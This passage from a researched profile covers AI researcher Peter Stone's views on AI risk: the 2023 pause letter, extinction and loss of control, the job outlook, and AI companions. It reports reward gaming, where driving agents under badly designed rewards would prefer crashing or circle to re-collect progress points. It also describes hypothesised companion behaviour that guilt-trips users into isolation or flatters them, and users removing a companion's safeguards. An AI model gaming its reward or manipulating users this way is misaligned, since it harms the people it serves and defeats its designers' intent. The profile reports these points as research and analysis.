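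Some Sony AI researchers see this as a matter of principle. James MacGlashan, who helped lead the work on GT Sophy, complained to Sony AI that everyone had "glommed onto LLMs" and missed the question of how agents learn to act in real environments. That criticism is weaker now that general-purpose models carry out long tasks as agents. Stone instead stressed the connection between reinforcement learning and LLMs. He pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, was one of the main differences between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

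The contrast has exceptions, since Stone also co-wrote a 2025 paper on a compact vision model that handles several tasks. But GT Sophy and Ace both resemble the AI that his panel described in 2016, specialised systems that took years to build carefully. His post gives him long experience of how agents respond to the rewards people write for them, but less direct experience of the systems most discussed in the current argument about extinction.

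## What Stone himself has said about AI risk

Stone's clearest public step on AI risk was signing an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation focused on technological dangers to humanity. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Stone's entry in a copy of the signatory list in Machine Learning Times gives his university posts, his chairmanship of AI100 and his honours, but not his job at Sony. Dallas Innovates' *Elon Musk, Other Tech Leaders Call for 6-Month Pause* also lists him among the Texan signers.

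### Why he signed the 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or become nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree to one quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, but a signature alone doesn't show which of these worries a person shared.

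Stone explained his own reasons to NPR on 29 March, in an interview reproduced in KVPR's *An open letter signed by tech leaders, researchers proposes delaying AI development* (2023). He thought companies were building each generation of models before anyone understood the last one. He mentioned political persuasion and intellectual property, but he was most concerned by the number of areas in which nobody had yet explored what the models could do. He compared this to going straight from inventing the Model T to a national highway system with cars doing 80 miles an hour, without time to work out the rules.

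Stone thought a pause, if anyone could enforce it, would give academics time to teach the public what to expect from the models and governments time to work out how to regulate them. He thought people tended to give the models too much credit. He did not expect a pause, since companies had no incentive to stop beyond the "moral compass" of their developers, but he hoped the letter would raise awareness. He was firmly against stopping AI research altogether and expected the research to make the world much better if people handled it well.

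Stone supported temporarily slowing one kind of AI development, mainly because he thought society was unprepared. His case for the pause did not depend on believing that the next model might kill everyone.

### Extinction and loss of control

That same week, Stone said he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers, according to the WIRED story *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. The story doesn't specify which parts he disagreed with.

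A year later, Stone co-wrote an article that took catastrophe more seriously. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), published in Communications of the ACM, sets out ten priorities for AI research and policy. Its four authors were all founders or leaders of AI100. The tenth priority is the study of catastrophic outcomes, including fast-spreading pathogens designed with AI and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". The four called for failsafe designs, simulated attacks and constant monitoring, as well as laws to keep powerful systems off the market if they fail to meet standards of due diligence. These measures go well beyond the six-month pause sought in the letter, though a joint article can't show how strongly each author felt about each item.

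Stone gave his own view in *Can AI Ever Replace a Human?*, the edited transcript of a conversation at a synagogue in Austin, apparently from mid-2024. On the idea that unchecked AI could be a serious existential threat, he said "I tend to discount this perspective", but added that people could not completely dismiss it. He considered it much less likely than existential threats from nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The comparison is hard to use because these categories can overlap, as with the engineered pandemic included among the AI catastrophes in the article he had just co-written.

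Stone gave his reasons when the host asked about futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers would match the brain's processing power by about 2030 and so set off an intelligence explosion. Stone replied that intelligence also needs the right algorithms, which researchers did not fully have. He said that robots still couldn't put away laundry, and that language models learned which words tend to follow which but had no model of why a pen pushed off a table falls. He also pointed to AI-generated videos of gymnasts that showed impossible movements and extra limbs. He accepted that a tipping point might be coming, but said "that's not what it feels like from where I stand".

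Some of this looks weaker now. AI agents that write software often have to work out why a program fails, which is a practical form of causal reasoning. His point about physical skill has held up better, although Sony AI's table-tennis robot has since narrowed that gap too. His latest traceable remarks on extinction are from 2024, so it is unknown whether he has changed his mind. The description of his April 2026 interview on ACM's ByteCast podcast mentions robot soccer, teamwork between unfamiliar agents and AI education, but not catastrophic risk. No statement was found in which he gives a probability of human extinction from AI, gives a date for superhuman AI, or answers Russell's criticism of the 2016 report.

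### Badly designed rewards

Stone has engaged more closely with how to specify what a machine should pursue, a technical question behind the worry about control. In the synagogue conversation he retold the standard story of a computer that is told to make paper clips and kills everyone to get more resources. He described the problem as writing a reward function that produces what people meant rather than what they literally said.

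Stone would like to replace the word "alignment" with "alignability". Critics of alignment ask whose preferences a system should follow. Stone answers that programmers should not decide this, but should build systems whose objectives users can set, so that driverless cars could behave differently in Austin, Stockholm and Tokyo according to what people there want. This addresses the critics' question, but a system that accepts whatever goal its users choose will accept a bad one, so alignability needs some limit on what users may ask for. Stone's own list of possible deciders included an autocratic process.

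He had already worked on the underlying problem with W. Bradley Knox, then a researcher at Bosch and UT Austin. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight "sanity checks" for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning, ten of which it analysed in detail.

The first check is for rewards that encourage a supposedly good way of driving instead of measuring the result. Thirteen of the 19 publications failed it. One formula penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Other checks cover outcomes that the designer left out or counted twice, and loopholes such as driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly.

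The second check compares two drives that people would have no trouble ranking. In one, the car travels well for half the route and then crashes. In the other, it never leaves its parking place. Knox and colleagues could score both drives under nine of the ten formulas, and seven preferred the crash. One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

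reward = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

The symbol Δ means the change since the last step. The car earns one point for each metre of progress (d) and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed (v). It loses 0.00002 points if a collision does the maximum damage (c), and two points each for moving fully onto the pavement (s) and fully into the other lane (o). The totals below are for a one-kilometre route and a speed of 60 km/h.

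| Drive | Progress | Speed | Damage | Wrong lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives 400 m safely, then stops for good | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Leaves its lane and crashes after 500 m | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Completes the route | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |

Knox and colleagues calculated the first, third and fourth totals, and the second follows from the same formula. A safe but useless drive of 400 metres scores about a hundred points less than a crash at 500 metres. The formula ranks a completed trip highest, so its flaw might go unnoticed as long as the car drives well. The flaw matters when the car must choose between giving up on the trip and risking a crash.

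Putting these drives in the right order isn't enough, because the size of the penalty also determines how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a designer adds an extra penalty P for a crash, and the car completes N trips for every crash. Driving and staying parked are then equally good when

1003N + 501 − P = 0

If the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive about 10,000 kilometres per crash (N = 10,000), the crash penalty P has to be roughly ten million points, whereas the original penalty for a total wreck was 0.00002.

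On this third check, one of the two formulas that ranked parking above crashing would allow a crash about every kilometre, and the other would allow one every 110 metres. None of the nine formulas required safer driving than is estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

Knox and colleagues accept that a learner facing enormous penalties may find that the safest policy is never to move. They think designers should deal with this by starting from a reasonably good driver, or by raising the crash penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Their figures also depend on assumed routes and speeds. They tested formulas from research, mostly in simulators, and one came from a racing game, so the results don't show that commercial driverless cars would choose to crash.

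All eight research teams that described their method had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, because a reward that works with one learning program in one setting may fail elsewhere. GT Sophy's hand-tuned rewards are easier to defend because they were for a game, but they suggest that the practice is hard to avoid.

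### Misuse and concentrated power

In 2024 Stone mostly described harm from AI as something people do with it. "AI is not doing anything by itself", he said in "What Is AI, Anyway?", an episode of the UT Austin podcast *AI for the Rest of Us* apparently recorded in the first half of that year. He compared AI to cars, which make people more productive but also kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. He said society can use policy, regulation, industry standards and education to increase the benefits relative to the harms, although some harm will always remain.

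This is sensible as a statement about responsibility, since a company shouldn't be able to blame its software. But it fits poorly as a description of the technology, because Stone himself defines an autonomous agent as one that acts without needing human intervention. A person may choose an agent's goal without choosing, or even knowing about, a harmful step the agent takes to reach it.

In the synagogue conversation, Stone listed bias, misinformation, deepfakes and unchecked military use among the possible harms. Weapons made him most uneasy. He described a newspaper report on the development of killer robots in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and noted that some researchers had long wanted treaties to keep any robot that could take a life under human control. He said that the meaning of "control" was becoming blurred, and that a country fighting for survival might go ahead regardless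 of the ethics, which would push others to follow. He called this scary. His panel's 2016 report had left out military AI.

He also worried that a few private companies had become the only organisations able to train the largest models, and were racing one another. He favoured a publicly funded alternative, shared by many countries as CERN's particle accelerator is. Horvitz and colleagues likewise asked for better access to data and computing power for university researchers. They recommended technical markers of where content comes from to counter disinformation, backed by new laws that protect civil liberties. They also wanted diplomacy on AI to include authoritarian governments.

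### Jobs

Stone has consistently been calm about AI's effect on the number of jobs, but he is more concerned about who gets the money. In the 2024 podcast he expected AI to make people more capable rather than replace them. He pointed out that dishwashing machines had eliminated jobs washing dishes, but people found other work, including in the factories that made the machines. At the synagogue he added that societies tend to avoid a backlash as long as total wealth grows and they can divide it fairly. He saw a real danger that wealth would become concentrated, and said this sometimes fuels revolution.

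In June 2025, ACM asked Stone whether his views on jobs and the economy had changed since 2016. He said they had perhaps changed in some details, but "most of what we wrote in that report still holds up". Because the question was about employment, his answer doesn't reaffirm everything in the report, and in particular it doesn't reaffirm the finding about threats to humankind.

He repeated the panel's forecast that "AI will likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term", and would also create new kinds of jobs that are harder to imagine in advance than the ones people lose. He also repeated its forecast that the sudden replacement of all human jobs within a single generation was "highly unlikely". The panel had added that AI would gradually enter almost every sector and require a shift away from human labour wherever computers could take over.

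The first forecast is most open to doubt in software, where general-purpose agents now handle day-long tasks. Once a machine can do most of the tasks in a job, there is little difference between replacing tasks and replacing the job. Employers can also respond by hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, so a lack of mass redundancies would not prove the forecast right. But a fall in hiring would not necessarily be due to AI, since interest rates and earlier over-hiring can also cause one. The forecast is also vague, because the panel never put a date on "the near term".

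Machines have not replaced all human work in the ten years since 2016. But a generation lasts 25 or 30 years, so the second forecast still has well over a decade to run. In 2025, Stone expected industries to need most or all of the time until 2035 just to make full use of the generative models they already had. He thought experts in AI and in each trade would have to build the applications together. This is his best argument for gradual change, and it is weaker if a general-purpose agent can do much of that work itself.

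### Harm to users

Stone has used his strongest language about AI replacing human care. He told the synagogue audience that a start-up had approached him about replacing human therapists with chatbots, and that he wanted nothing to do with such a "horrible idea". He regards caring for another person as a deeply human act that AI might assist but should not take over, and his objection held even if the software worked well most of the time. Horvitz and colleagues had listed psychological dependence on AI companions among the slower effects that researchers should track.

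He returned to the subject with Knox, by then at UT Austin, and seven others from fields including psychology, communication, law and English. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended, so an ordinary chatbot can qualify. They define harm as leaving people worse off than they would be without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is demanding, because a companion could be better than nothing and still do harm.

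Their framework traces a companion's trait back to its possible causes and forward to the harm it might do. One example is what they call high attachment anxiety, meaning needy or jealous behaviour. A company may train its companion to keep users engaged, and the training data may include many jealous lovers from fiction and online forums. The companion then makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye or spending time with friends. Users may become isolated and less free to run their own lives. Each link is a hypothesis that researchers could test and a point where designers or regulators could step in.

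Another trait is that the relationship has no natural end. One user of the companion app Replika worried about what would happen to the chatbot if he could no longer talk to it. Building in a death might make things worse, since children grieved when their Tamagotchi virtual pets died of neglect in the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could end its role with a similarly happy story.

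The opposite problem arises when a company withdraws a product that people have grown attached to. Among the group's examples are owners in Japan who held mourning ceremonies for their AIBO robot dogs after Sony, Stone's employer, stopped repairing them. Possible remedies include insurance to keep the servers running, or a contract that requires the company to release its code. The fourth trait the group examines in detail is a companion's tendency to make people feel protective of it. The group discusses fourteen others more briefly, including flattery and the ability to hold thousands of relationships at once.

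The paper describes possible harms but doesn't measure them. The group included a trait if its members found it plausibly harmful, and drew on science fiction as well as real incidents. They say that most of the causal links are speculative, and acknowledge that companions may also help people, for instance by improving their emotional well-being. One of their hypotheses connects harm to individuals with the larger question of control. If users learn that a company has restricted their companion's abilities, they may feel pressure to free it, and by doing so remove safeguards that protect other people.
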